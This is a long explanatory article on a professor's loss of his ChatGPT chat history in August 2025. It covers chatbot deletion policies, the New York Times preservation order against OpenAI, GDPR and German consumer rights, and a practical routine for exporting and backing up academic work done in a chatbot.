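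Training controls seem to be especially hard to understand. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), people said how willing they would be to use a chatbot for emotional conversations if it had a particular privacy control. Deletion was among the most popular controls. The option to refuse training was among the least popular, partly because people did not understand it. Only 14% of those shown this option had used it in emotional conversations.

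Some users also misunderstand how deletion works. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, found that some thought they could erase their data by typing "Delete" into the chat.

### Which services offer a bin

Anyone used to office software would naturally expect a recovery period, as Bucher did. Windows has a Recycle Bin and Google Drive has a trash folder. Janko at Warp Speed's *Forgiveness in UI design* describes Gmail's two long-standing layers of protection, an undo link straight after deletion and a trash folder that keeps messages for 30 days. A professor who drafts a grant application in ChatGPT is doing work he would otherwise do in these programs, so he could easily assume that ChatGPT offered the same protection.

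ChatGPT's approach is not unusual among large chatbots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells users to confirm a deletion, then removes the conversation from their history immediately and from its back-end systems within 30 days. Roboin's *How to delete Grok conversation history* (2026) explains that users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, cannot normally restore a deleted conversation, although X may store it internally for 30 days or longer. All three companies may therefore keep a chat for weeks after the user loses access to it.

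TypingMind, a smaller service, does let users restore chats from a "Recently Deleted Chats" section within 30 days of deleting them. Its *Cloud sync* (2025) announced the feature on 12 September 2025, weeks after Bucher's loss.

OpenAI had not followed with a bin or an undo for deleted chats by late October 2026. Neither appears in the entries from mid-August to 30 October in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which do include a Privacy Center that gathers the privacy settings in one place and a way to save a temporary chat. On 20 October the company introduced locked chats, which stay in the account but out of the ordinary history until the user enters a four-digit PIN or unlocks them with the device. A bin behind the same lock would remove much of the privacy risk, because someone who picked up an unlocked phone could not read what its owner had just deleted.

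## Were the chats really gone?

OpenAI may have held some of Bucher's work for weeks after he lost access to his chats in August 2025, though not in a form that would have helped him. In May, a New York court had ordered the company to keep the chats its users deleted, and the order was still in force when his disappeared.

### What OpenAI does with a deleted chat

Data can still exist after a user loses access to it, as happens after a soft delete. Companies also make backups to protect against broken hardware and bad updates, and these can outlast the original. According to OpenAI's help page on retention, when an organisation deletes a file from its ChatGPT workspace, software that requests it may get the error "File not found in workspace", yet OpenAI may keep a backup for up to 30 more days.

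A deleted chat goes through a similar stage. It leaves the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it during that time, and OpenAI could erase the chat well before that deadline. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), first published that June, gives the same rule for Plus accounts, so it almost certainly applied in August.

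OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for longer than usual if security or the law requires it. It also doesn't promise to erase a chat that it has already de-identified by removing the identifying details and cutting the link to the account. This may apply to some of Bucher's conversations, because he had apparently left the training switch on until that day, so OpenAI could have set some of his text aside for training. Such copies would be useless to him, because nobody could tell which ones were his.

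Deleting a chat does not delete files saved separately in ChatGPT's file library, and files in a project stay there until the user deletes them or the project. If the project rule already applied in August 2025, pressing "Delete all" should have removed the chats from Bucher's folders and left any files behind. He wrote that the folders "were emptied". If he meant files as well as chats, a software fault looks a little more likely than the button as the cause. But the passages quoted in the press describe only chats in those folders, and he may not have kept any files there.

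OpenAI's statement to *Nature* that nobody can recover deleted content fits these rules. It concerns access, so it would be true even if a copy still existed. Bucher understood support to mean that everything disappears without a trace, which is a much stronger claim. OpenAI's ordinary rules don't guarantee that chats are erased on the day they are deleted, and in August 2025 a court order barred the company from erasing them at all.

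### The order of 13 May 2025

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. They claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its replies. Saved replies are evidence for that claim, so the publishers objected that OpenAI was destroying evidence by erasing chats.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could set deleted chats apart, or anonymise them, to protect users' privacy. By May OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May, in *Order* (Wang, 2025), she directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might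 require it.

The order applied only going forward, so chats that OpenAI had already erased stayed erased. Whether it covered a chat depended on when the user deleted it, not when they wrote it, so it covered a 2023 conversation deleted in August 2025.

Wang's second *Order* (2025), dated 16 May, explains why she cared about deleted chats. She imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to read New York Times articles without paying, heard about the lawsuit, and asked OpenAI to delete his chats. If many people did this, the remaining chats would make infringement look rarer than it was. OpenAI answered that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could review, and that the publishers were only guessing about the rest. In a letter of 14 May, OpenAI (2025) objected that it would now have to ignore a user's attempt to delete a conversation about a relative's health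 or immigration status.

Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June, according to MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025). He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. The order was therefore still in force at the start of August.

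The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large companies and universities. Bucher had Plus. If he had used a university's Edu account instead, OpenAI could have erased his chats on the normal schedule.

Wang wrote of "output log data", which literally means ChatGPT's replies and not the user's prompts, but OpenAI seems to have kept both. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) describes the order as covering the model's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI told users that it had to retain deleted "chats". Even the replies would have contained a good deal of Bucher's work, because when someone pastes in a paragraph and asks for a better version, the reply usually repeats most of the paragraph. The order does not mention uploaded files.

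OpenAI stored the material in a separate, secure system under a legal hold, which is a duty to keep data as possible evidence in a lawsuit. Only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. The publishers did not automatically receive any of it. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang repeatedly assured OpenAI that users' data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

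The preservation order lasted a little over four months. The publishers and OpenAI agreed to end it, and the Southern District of New York approved their agreement on 9 October 2025 in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended retroactively, as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

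| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Wang declines to make OpenAI preserve all chat logs |
| 13 May 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to keep log data it would otherwise delete |
| 16 May 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
| 27 May 2025 | Wang clarifies that the order excludes ChatGPT Enterprise |
| 5 June 2025 | OpenAI tells its users about the order |
| 26 June 2025 | Stein rejects OpenAI's objection |
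| **August 2025** | **Bucher loses his chats** |
| 26 September 2025 | OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ends |
| 9 October 2025 | The court approves the agreement, which releases European data |
| 22 October 2025 | OpenAI announces the end of the order to its users |
| January 2026 | *Nature* publishes Bucher's column |

### Did OpenAI keep European chats too?

Under the October agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep European chats. The agreement doesn't state how the company had treated them before, which is what matters for a professor in Cologne.

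Wang made no exception for Europe in either of her May orders, although OpenAI had told her in January that privacy laws "throughout the country and the world" gave users a right to delete their data. She quoted part of that argument in the order but still applied the order to data covered by those laws. OpenAI clearly read it as worldwide, because it complained in a letter the next day that it would have to disregard its legal and regulatory commitments to people around the world.

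In June OpenAI published answers to users' questions, including whether the order violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It replied that it was taking steps to comply with the order "because we must follow the law", and that the demand did not meet its own privacy standards. It did not say that European chats were exempt, which could have reassured Europeans if it were true.

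The best evidence that OpenAI had stored European chats is the wording of the agreement. OpenAI would continue to preserve the data it had "already preserved and segregated", except for European data. There would be little reason for that exception if the stored data included none from Europe. In its update of 22 October, OpenAI also tells users that it is "no longer required" to retain conversations from the region, which implies that it had been.

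The exception might have been a precaution. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited has provided ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland since 15 February 2024. A lawyer could have argued that an order in an American lawsuit did not reach that company's customers. But OpenAI did not make this argument in its letter or its answers to users, where it would have been very useful.

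In Germany, the University of Duisburg-Essen also took the order seriously. Its privacy notice for staff and students, *Chat AI Login*, warned that OpenAI might log any interaction with ChatGPT until further notice and that the logs might be used in the lawsuit. The notice doesn't establish what OpenAI actually stored. Campbell (2026), in a law review article, treats the order as an example of a conflict between American and European law, which could exist only if the order applied to European users. The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, attribute the later exception to privacy compliance, although the agreement gives no reason.

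So OpenAI very probably did keep deleted European chats between May and September 2025.

### What may have survived

If Bucher's chats went through ChatGPT's normal deletion process in August 2025, the order's terms covered them. He had a Plus account, OpenAI "would otherwise" have erased his chats, and the order had no European exception yet. OpenAI may well have held at least ChatGPT's side of his conversations while he was asking its support service for them back.

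This is an inference, since the press accounts of his loss don't mention the lawsuit and the court papers don't mention him. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it held his chats.

The inference also depends on how the chats disappeared. It is strongest if he pressed "Delete all", because OpenAI had to intercept ordinary deletions like that. It is harder to judge if a fault in the training switch erased the chats. OpenAI told the court that compliance was not a "switch-flip" and required significant engineering work, and a system built to catch normal deletions might have missed chats destroyed by a bug. If he pressed "Archive all", the order is irrelevant, because the chats would never have left his account.

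The exact day of deletion could matter too. If the chats were deleted in the last few days of August, OpenAI's usual 30 days would have ended after 26 September. The order may then have made no difference, but a copy could still have existed for some weeks under the normal rules. OpenAI's own dates suggest that such copies are common. It says the data it still holds for the lawsuit comes from April to September 2025, although Wang issued the order only in mid-May. Chats deleted in late April were probably still waiting for erasure when the order arrived.

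OpenAI has probably erased any copy it was holding by now. The October agreement allowed it to erase European data but set no deadline, and OpenAI had fought the order for months, so it had good reason to act quickly. Most of Bucher's requests presumably came from Cologne, and the same exception covered any he made on visits home to Switzerland. It might not have covered any chats from a conference trip to the United States. The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep logs from accounts linked to certain internet domains, wherever the users are, but those domains belong mostly to small news sites and do not include the University of Cologne's.

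The chats may really have been gone by January 2026, when OpenAI told *Nature* that deleted content could not be recovered. In August or September 2025, the same answer could have been true only in the sense that Bucher had no way to retrieve them.

### Why a held copy was not a backup

An owner can restore a backup when the original fails, but a legal hold keeps a copy for a court, and the owner may never learn that it exists. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI began preserving deleted chats in mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June, more than three weeks later. Some users were angry that their "deleted" chats still existed, whereas Bucher would have complained that he couldn't get his back.

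The people he could reach couldn't open the store. OpenAI limited access to a few legal and security employees, so a support agent who looked at his account would have seen the same blank page that he did. Even the employees with access could use the data only to meet legal obligations, and returning a grant application to a customer who had lost it doesn't obviously count as one. (Whether European law gave him a right to demand a copy is a separate question.)

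Retrieval would also have been slow. In a memorandum of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses chat logs before moving them to long-term "offline" storage. After that, only a few details, such as the date of a conversation, remain searchable. To find every chat that mentions a given phrase, OpenAI would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. The memorandum describes OpenAI's log storage in general, but the separate store for deleted chats may have worked differently.

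OpenAI can get old chats out of storage when it has to. In the same month that Bucher lost his, the publishers sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, chosen from a catalogue of conversation details, and it began retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying them as a sample for the lawsuit. Wang describes these as "retained" logs in a later *Order*, so they were not the deleted chats that OpenAI had set aside, and the long dispute over who could see them doesn't directly bear on Bucher's case. Recovering one account's chats would have been a much smaller job if OpenAI could look them up by account. It probably could, because under the October agreement it searched for accounts by domain and agreed to preserve their logs.

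Bucher also could not have relied on the copy lasting. Lawyers for OpenAI and the publishers negotiated when OpenAI could stop preserving European chats, and their agreement did not require anyone to tell users. If he had learned of the copy in November and asked for it, he might have been a few weeks too late.

### The customer whose data came back

Windows Central compares Bucher's loss with that of Abdelkader Boudih, a software engineer who lost ten years of data the same summer and got most of it back. Boudih kept his work on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage. According to his *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (2025), AWS asked him to verify his account in July 2025, found his document unreadable, and terminated the account on 23 July. The next day he asked support, "Does my data still exist?" Five days later, after several evasive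 replies, AWS told him it had terminated the resources on his account.

Boudih published his complaint at the start of August. Two days later Tarus Balog, an AWS employee, wrote to say he would try to find the data. Balog was not optimistic, because he couldn't imagine AWS telling a customer his data was gone when it wasn't. He took the case to senior managers, and on the morning of 6 August Boudih had his account back. Boudih reports in *AWS Restored My Account* (2025) that AWS had only stopped his rented machines, which kept their contents. It had terminated his database but still had a snapshot of it from 19 July. He did lose his last few weeks of work.

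Most of this is Boudih's own account, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* relies largely on his blog. AWS told the site that it routinely suspends accounts that fail verification, but did not explain why support had said the data was terminated. Boudih accuses the support agents of deceiving him, but also suggests they may have believed the data was gone because they couldn't see the systems that still held it.

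That explanation could also apply to OpenAI's support staff. Bucher got the same answer from an AI agent and a human employee, but if both were looking at the same account screen, the second answer added little to the first. Boudih got a different answer only when someone with more authority looked somewhere else. The press accounts don't show whether anyone at OpenAI made a similar check for Bucher.

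But Boudih had never asked AWS to delete anything, and by his account AWS's published policy is to keep a closed account's data for 90 days so that the customer can reopen it, so restoring his machines broke no promise. OpenAI, by contrast, promises users that a deleted chat will not come back. An employee who restored one would need to be sure that the deletion was a mistake and that the person asking owned the account. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether it is the software or company policy that prevents support from restoring a chat during the 30 days.

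An employee like Balog could still have checked whether Bucher's chats were in the archive or hidden by a fault. In either case, the employee might have recovered everything within days. If Bucher had deleted the chats, the employee might have found that a copy existed under the legal hold but that they had no authority to give it to him.

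## What rights did European law give him?

OpenAI reportedly gave Bucher "privacy by design" as the reason for the loss. This is a legal duty in the European Union, but it includes protecting people's data from accidental loss as well as deleting it, so it is a good defence only if he asked for the deletion.

### What privacy by design requires

The duty comes from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For ChatGPT users in Germany, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited, according to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024), the version apparently in force when Bucher lost his chats.

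Article 25, *Data protection by design and by default*, requires the controller to build the GDPR's data-protection principles into its product, both when designing it and while running it. The controller may take account of cost, available technology and the risks to people. The article gives the example of data minimisation, which means holding no more personal data than necessary, and deleting data promptly serves that principle.

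But Article 5's principles also include security, which covers protection "against accidental loss, destruction or damage". Erasing two years of a customer's chats because he changed the wrong setting does minimise the data a company holds, but it may breach the security requirement. Under Article 32, a controller must also, where appropriate, be able to restore access to personal data promptly after a physical or technical incident.

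These rules don't give every user a right to undo a deletion. Article 32 covers incidents such as a failed disk or a bad update, and it isn't obvious that a user deleting his own chats counts as one. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep data it no longer needs, but it doesn't forbid a short recovery period.

The defence is weakest if it means what Bucher took it to mean, that refusing data sharing deletes everything. In the 2024 policy, OpenAI gives different legal grounds for different uses of a chat. It provides the service because its contract with the user requires that, and it trains models because it has a "legitimate interest" in improving them. A user who objects to training leaves the contract untouched, so OpenAI still has a reason to keep his history. (This also makes "data consent" the wrong legal term for the training switch, because OpenAI does not rely on consent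 to train.)

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything* (2026), Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, recommends that chatbot companies let people keep their full history with training turned off. He bases his recommendations partly on privacy by design. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT has let users keep their full history with training off since 2024.

Belshaw is more sympathetic to OpenAI. He once wiped his phone by accidentally triggering its "duress" password, and was thankful that it worked as promised. The comparison is fair if Bucher pressed "Delete all", but not if he pressed the training switch, because a duress password is meant to destroy data and the switch is not.

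### Which parts of the chats were his personal data?

The GDPR protects information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't protect academic work as such, so it may not cover some of what Bucher lost.

His name, the career history in a grant application and an e-mail about his plans are clearly his personal data. The prompts saved under his account probably are too, because they largely reflect his knowledge and way of thinking. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's written answers were his personal data, partly for this reason.

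Under the same ruling, the exam answers he analysed in ChatGPT were his students' personal data if anyone could link them to the students. The students have rights over those answers too, and the university has duties towards the students.

A paragraph of textbook biology that ChatGPT wrote for a lecture is harder to classify. It contains nothing about Bucher, though it shows what he asked for. In a 2014 case about residence permits, the Court held that the facts about an applicant in an official's file were personal data but the legal analysis was not. By that reasoning, the biology paragraph might not be personal data even if the prompt that produced it was.

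OpenAI might not have made such a fine distinction. Its policy lists prompts and uploads among the personal data it collects. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of six AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint and found that ChatGPT's terms treat both inputs and outputs as personal data. A company's documents can't change the legal definition, but OpenAI would look odd refusing a request for material it had called personal data.

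### What he could have asked for

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of their personal data. Article 20, on portability, lets them take the data they provided to another service in a format that software can read. This right applies when a company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, as OpenAI does when it answers prompts. Article 17 lets people have their data erased. Article 18 lets them restrict what a company does with their data, which can mean requiring the company to store it and do almost nothing else with it.

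| Right | Before the deletion | In the next 30 days | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy (Article 15) | The personal data in all his chats | Whatever OpenAI still stored, at least in principle | Any surviving copy, and records of the deletion |
| Portability (Article 20) | His prompts and uploads, but probably not ChatGPT's replies | The same, if OpenAI still stored them | The same, if a copy survived |
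| Restriction (Article 18) | Little practical use | A hold on erasure, if he needed the data for a legal claim | The same, if a copy survived |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Removal of chats he no longer wanted | No help in getting them back | Removal of any copy that OpenAI had no legal reason to keep |

Before August 2025, his simplest option was ChatGPT's data export, which sends users a downloadable copy of their chats. With the export, he would not have had to argue about which sentences were personal data.

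After the deletion, he would have had to rely on his legal right to a copy of his data. Article 15 of the GDPR appears to cover a deleted chat that is still waiting for erasure, because the GDPR counts storage as a form of processing. It may also cover a copy that OpenAI was holding under the American preservation order. OpenAI says that nobody can recover a deleted chat through ChatGPT or support, but a company can supply a copy without putting anything back into the account. OpenAI might object that the order restricted the use of the preserved copy, or that it could not reasonably find his text, though neither objection is obviously right.

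Timing would have been a bigger problem. A company normally has a month to answer a request, and can take up to two months more for a complicated one. OpenAI aims to erase deleted chats within 30 days, so even an answer that met the deadline could arrive after the chats were gone. To be safe, Bucher would also have had to ask OpenAI to restrict the data on the grounds that he needed it for a legal claim, which few people would think to do just after losing their work.

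The 2024 policy also did not include the deadline. It mentions 30 days for temporary chats but gives no figure for ordinary chats that a user deletes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Europe privacy policy, adding new data categories* describes a later revision that explains the main controls in the policy itself. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, states the 30-day rule.

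The GDPR doesn't require people to cite an article or fill in a form to request a copy of their data, so his messages to support might have counted as a request. But if he asked only for his account to be restored, OpenAI could reasonably have treated the messages as a technical complaint.

Even if every chat is gone, an access request could be worth sending because it might show what happened. Under the 2024 policy, OpenAI collected the date and time of users' requests, the features they used and the actions they took. In the 2026 policy, OpenAI adds that it keeps an audit record when someone asks it to delete personal data. If Bucher pressed "Delete all", OpenAI may have a record of it.

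Such a record would probably fall within Article 15. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that a bank customer was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted his data, information the bank had recorded in its logs. But OpenAI may have erased its logs from August 2025, and its audit records may cover only formal requests, not the use of a button in ChatGPT's settings.

### Deletion on request or a data breach?

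If Bucher pressed "Delete all" by mistake, OpenAI has a good defence. It carried out what looked like a valid request and couldn't have known that he meant to do something else. Delaying every deletion in case the customer had made a mistake would fail those who did want their data deleted.

He could still complain that OpenAI's design lacked appropriate protection against accidental loss if one unconfirmed click erased everything. Article 25 lets a company consider cost, but a confirmation prompt costs very little. His case would be much weaker if he had clicked through a clear prompt, because he could then object only to the lack of a bin for recovering deleted chats.

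His own column would not help his case, because a lawyer for OpenAI could quote his remark that the company deleted his information "the second I asked them to". He had only meant to test a setting.

If a fault erased the chats, the loss could count as a personal data breach, which Article 4(12) defines as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the accidental or unlawful destruction or loss of personal data. No outsider needs to be involved. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, calls accidental loss of access to data, or its accidental destruction, an "availability breach" (EDPB, 2025).

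OpenAI would then have had to record the breach in a register, however small it was. It would also have had to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* lists financial loss and limitation of rights among the possible harms. If the risk was high, OpenAI would have had to tell the people affected as well.

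The EDPB also expects organisations to act on any first alert and establish whether a breach has occurred. Bucher's message to support could have been that alert. OpenAI had to find out why the data had gone, so telling him that nobody could recover it would not have been enough.

The absence of a backup shows that OpenAI deletes data as it promises when a user requested the deletion, but if a fault caused the loss, it suggests that OpenAI may have lacked the ability to restore data, which Article 32 requires.

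OpenAI may also have deliberately built the training switch to erase chats, in which case the deletion was neither an accident nor something Bucher asked for. Erasure counts as processing under the GDPR, so it has to be lawful, fair and transparent. It would be hard to call the deletion fair when OpenAI's own help pages said it would not happen. If Bucher merely archived the chats, OpenAI destroyed nothing, and his main complaint would be about the support he received.

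Article 82 lets people claim compensation for damage caused by an infringement. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that an infringement alone is not enough, so Bucher would have to show that the loss damaged him, perhaps by forcing him to spend weeks rewriting. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a breach alone does not prove that it was inadequate. That would matter here because OpenAI has the code and the logs, while Bucher can only report that he saw a blank page.

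### What OpenAI's European terms promise

In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI doesn't promise backups or a way to recover chats. It commits to "reasonable skill and care" and professional diligence, but doesn't promise to offer the service forever or in its current form. If it closes an account, it will normally try to warn the user so that they can export their content. The terms include no similar promise for users who lose their chats but keep their accounts.

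They do include OpenAI's warning that opting out of training may in some cases limit how well the service can address a user's "specific use case", which makes Bucher's wish to test what would still work quite sensible. They include no warning that opting out will erase anything, so if the switch did erase his chats, he could argue that OpenAI had not delivered the service it described.

Under its terms, OpenAI does not take responsibility for loss if it has acted with professional diligence, unless the loss results from a breach of those terms or was reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. That exception is fairly generous to users, since OpenAI could easily foresee that a faulty deletion would destroy people's drafts.

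An addendum for "commercial or business use" is much harsher. It excludes damages for lost data and limits OpenAI's total liability to the last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. For someone paying €20 a month, that is about €240. The addendum also replaces the user's local law and courts with those of California. OpenAI doesn't define business use, and writing exams at a public university isn't clearly business use, though it isn't private use either.

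Pandit and colleagues examined six services in November 2025 and found that none promised stability or any level of performance, even to paying customers. They also report that ChatGPT's terms offer the service "as is", a phrase that does not appear in the undated copy of the European terms. They argue that such terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, but this is not a court ruling.

OpenAI's *Terms of use and privacy policy updates* confirms that Bucher's contract was already with OpenAI's Irish company when he lost his work. Some of the wording in OpenAI's terms may have changed since then.

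### Does a subscription used for work count?

A company's terms cannot remove consumers' legal rights, and OpenAI acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee covering its services. For digital services, the main EU law is Directive 2019/770, which requires a service to match its contract and to have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect of services of that type, including continuity and security.

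It is surely reasonable to expect a chat history to survive a change to the training setting. Whether users can reasonably expect a recycle bin is more doubtful, because several of ChatGPT's main rivals don't offer one either. The burden of proof would also favour Bucher, because when a fault appears during a continuing subscription, the supplier generally has to show that the service was as it should have been.

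The directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside his trade, business, craft or profession. Bucher used ChatGPT to write grant applications and prepare lectures, so at first sight he doesn't qualify.

German law defines consumers more broadly, excluding only people who buy mainly for a commercial or self-employed professional activity (section 13 of the German Civil Code). Bucher worked for a university, so if he bought the subscription himself, he was very probably a consumer in Germany even if he used it entirely for work. A freelance science editor who used it the same way probably would not be.

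This status would also help him against the addendum. If a company directs its business to Germany, a clause choosing California law can't deprive a German consumer of the mandatory protection of German law. The addendum also applies only as far as the law allows.

The remedies are modest, though. A consumer can ask the supplier to fix the service and, if that fails, demand a price reduction or end the contract. A reduction on €20 a month would not pay for rewriting one grant application. The directive leaves compensation to national law, and under German contract law Bucher would generally need to show that OpenAI breached the contract and that he suffered a loss he could express in money.

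### Is ChatGPT Plus GDPR-compliant?

Sorin Krammer, the strategy professor who criticised Bucher's column, claims that ChatGPT Plus does not comply with the GDPR. Italy's data-protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and later found that OpenAI had violated the GDPR (Ruschemeier, 2025, *Generative AI and Data Protection*).

The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to Syrenis, a company that sells privacy software, the violations included Article 25 and part of the duty to report data breaches. OpenAI was therefore relying on privacy by design less than a year after a regulator had found it in breach of that article. However, that finding concerned a lack of age checks, not deleted chats. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the decision may not be final.

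These findings concern what OpenAI did at particular times, so they don't establish that the Plus plan was unlawful in August 2025 or is now. OpenAI's current policy doesn't prove that the plan was or is lawful, either. It names a controller, lists users' rights and sets a period for deletion, all of which the GDPR calls for, but a company can publish a good policy and not follow it. iubenda's *OpenAI GDPR Compliance* notes that no certificate covers all of OpenAI's products and uses, and that compliance also depends on how the customer uses them.

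Krammer has a better case if he means that a university employee should not put other people's data into Plus. When an organisation uses an outside company to process personal data on its behalf, the GDPR requires a contract between them. OpenAI (2025) offers such a contract as a supplement to its Services Agreement. That agreement does not cover consumer services, according to a statement by OpenAI quoted in the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement*. A professor with a personal Plus account therefore lacks this contract, so he or his university could be in breach of the GDPR if he enters students' data. The lack of a contract does not make Plus unlawful for private use, such as planning his own holiday.

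### Has anyone complained?

The press accounts don't mention any complaint by Bucher to a regulator, lawsuit or ruling over his loss. The OECD database describes the loss as harm to property, but that wording comes from an AI-generated summary and has no legal force.

According to OpenAI's policy, its lead regulator is the Irish Data Protection Commission. Bucher could complain there or to the authority for North Rhine-Westphalia, the German state that includes Cologne. The German authority would normally involve the Irish regulator. Either complaint would be free, and a regulator can order a company to hand over information that a customer could not get from its support staff.

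He could also sue in Germany. The ordinary limitation period there is three years from the end of the year in which a person learns of the claim, so he probably has until the end of 2028.

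## How can academic work done in a chatbot be kept safe?

Many scientists now use AI as heavily as Bucher did. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. These figures may be a little high. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited people through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Many of the researchers also work for Google, which sells AI.

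In an OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists. All the scientists had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener than most. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Those chats may be the hardest to replace, because scientists often haven't written down their unfinished ideas anywhere else.

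Training hasn't kept up with researchers' use of AI tools. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them. These figures don't measure how many researchers keep copies of their chats.

### Exporting chats from ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* gives the steps for a data export, as of early December 2026:

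1. Sign in on the web, open the profile menu, and choose "Settings" and then "Data controls".
2. Under "Export data", choose "Export" and then "Confirm export".
3. Wait for an e-mail or text message, which can take up to seven days.
4. Download the ZIP file within 24 hours of receiving the message, while signed in to the same account.
5. Unpack the ZIP, open the file called index.html in a browser, select the unpacked folder, and search for some chats that matter.

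The phone apps have the same option. The training switch is also under "Data controls", so if Bucher meant to change that setting, an export button was probably on his screen. Notebookcheck says he apparently didn't use it.

The 24-hour limit on the download link is the easiest part of an export to get wrong. If a professor requests an export on Friday and the message arrives on Saturday morning, the link will expire before he returns to work on Monday. He can request another, but he will have to wait again. People who can't sign in can request their data through OpenAI's privacy portal, where the link may last for a different length of time.

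The ZIP contains the conversations in JSON, a text format that software reads easily but people find tiresome. The index.html page lets the user search and browse them on their own computer, without uploading anything.

Users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can export their data this way. Members of ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces can't, and have to ask whoever runs the workspace. OpenAI advises people who are moving a personal workspace into one of these plans to download and check their data first, because once the personal workspace is gone, they may not be able to open an old export link or request a new export.

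Users have to export their chats before losing them, because an export can't recover deleted chats. They also can't load exported chats back into the ChatGPT sidebar as separate chats. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* describes the nearest alternative, uploading the conversation file to a new chat. ChatGPT can then refer to the old conversations, but the upload doesn't bring back memories, custom instructions or files. If the conversation file is too large, the user has to split it.

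This method doesn't restore projects, so the user has to rebuild the folders by hand. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Feature Request*, a user asked for a way to move everything between accounts. The reply promised to log the request, including the transfer of chats and projects, and suggested uploading the file in the meantime.

An export from July 2025 would still have been very useful to Bucher. He could have searched two years of conversations for an old draft and kept working on it in a document, though he couldn't have continued the original chat.

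### A weekly routine for one grant application

A full export is too slow and clumsy to protect work that changes every day. It is safer to keep the main copy outside the chatbot from the start and use the chatbot to work on passages from it.

Suppose a plant scientist is writing a grant application with ChatGPT in November 2026. She keeps it in a folder on her university's network drive, which the IT department backs up. Each evening she pastes in the text she has accepted that day and saves a dated version. On Fridays she spends twenty minutes saving anything else she needs from ChatGPT. She exports her whole account monthly, most recently on Monday 2 November. At noon on Wednesday 18 November, she opens ChatGPT and finds her account empty.

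| What she keeps | In what form | How often | What she has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current text | A Word document, with a new dated version each time | Every evening | Wednesday morning's changes |
| Paragraphs she cut, and why | A second document | Fridays | Cuts made since Friday 13 November |
| Prompts worth using again | A plain text file | Fridays | New prompts since 13 November |
| Decisions, such as dropping an experiment | A dated list, one line for each | Fridays | The latest entries, most of which she can remember |
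| Files she uploaded to the project | The originals, in the same folder | Before uploading | Nothing |
| The complete chats | The ZIP file from the data export | Monthly | Conversations since 2 November |

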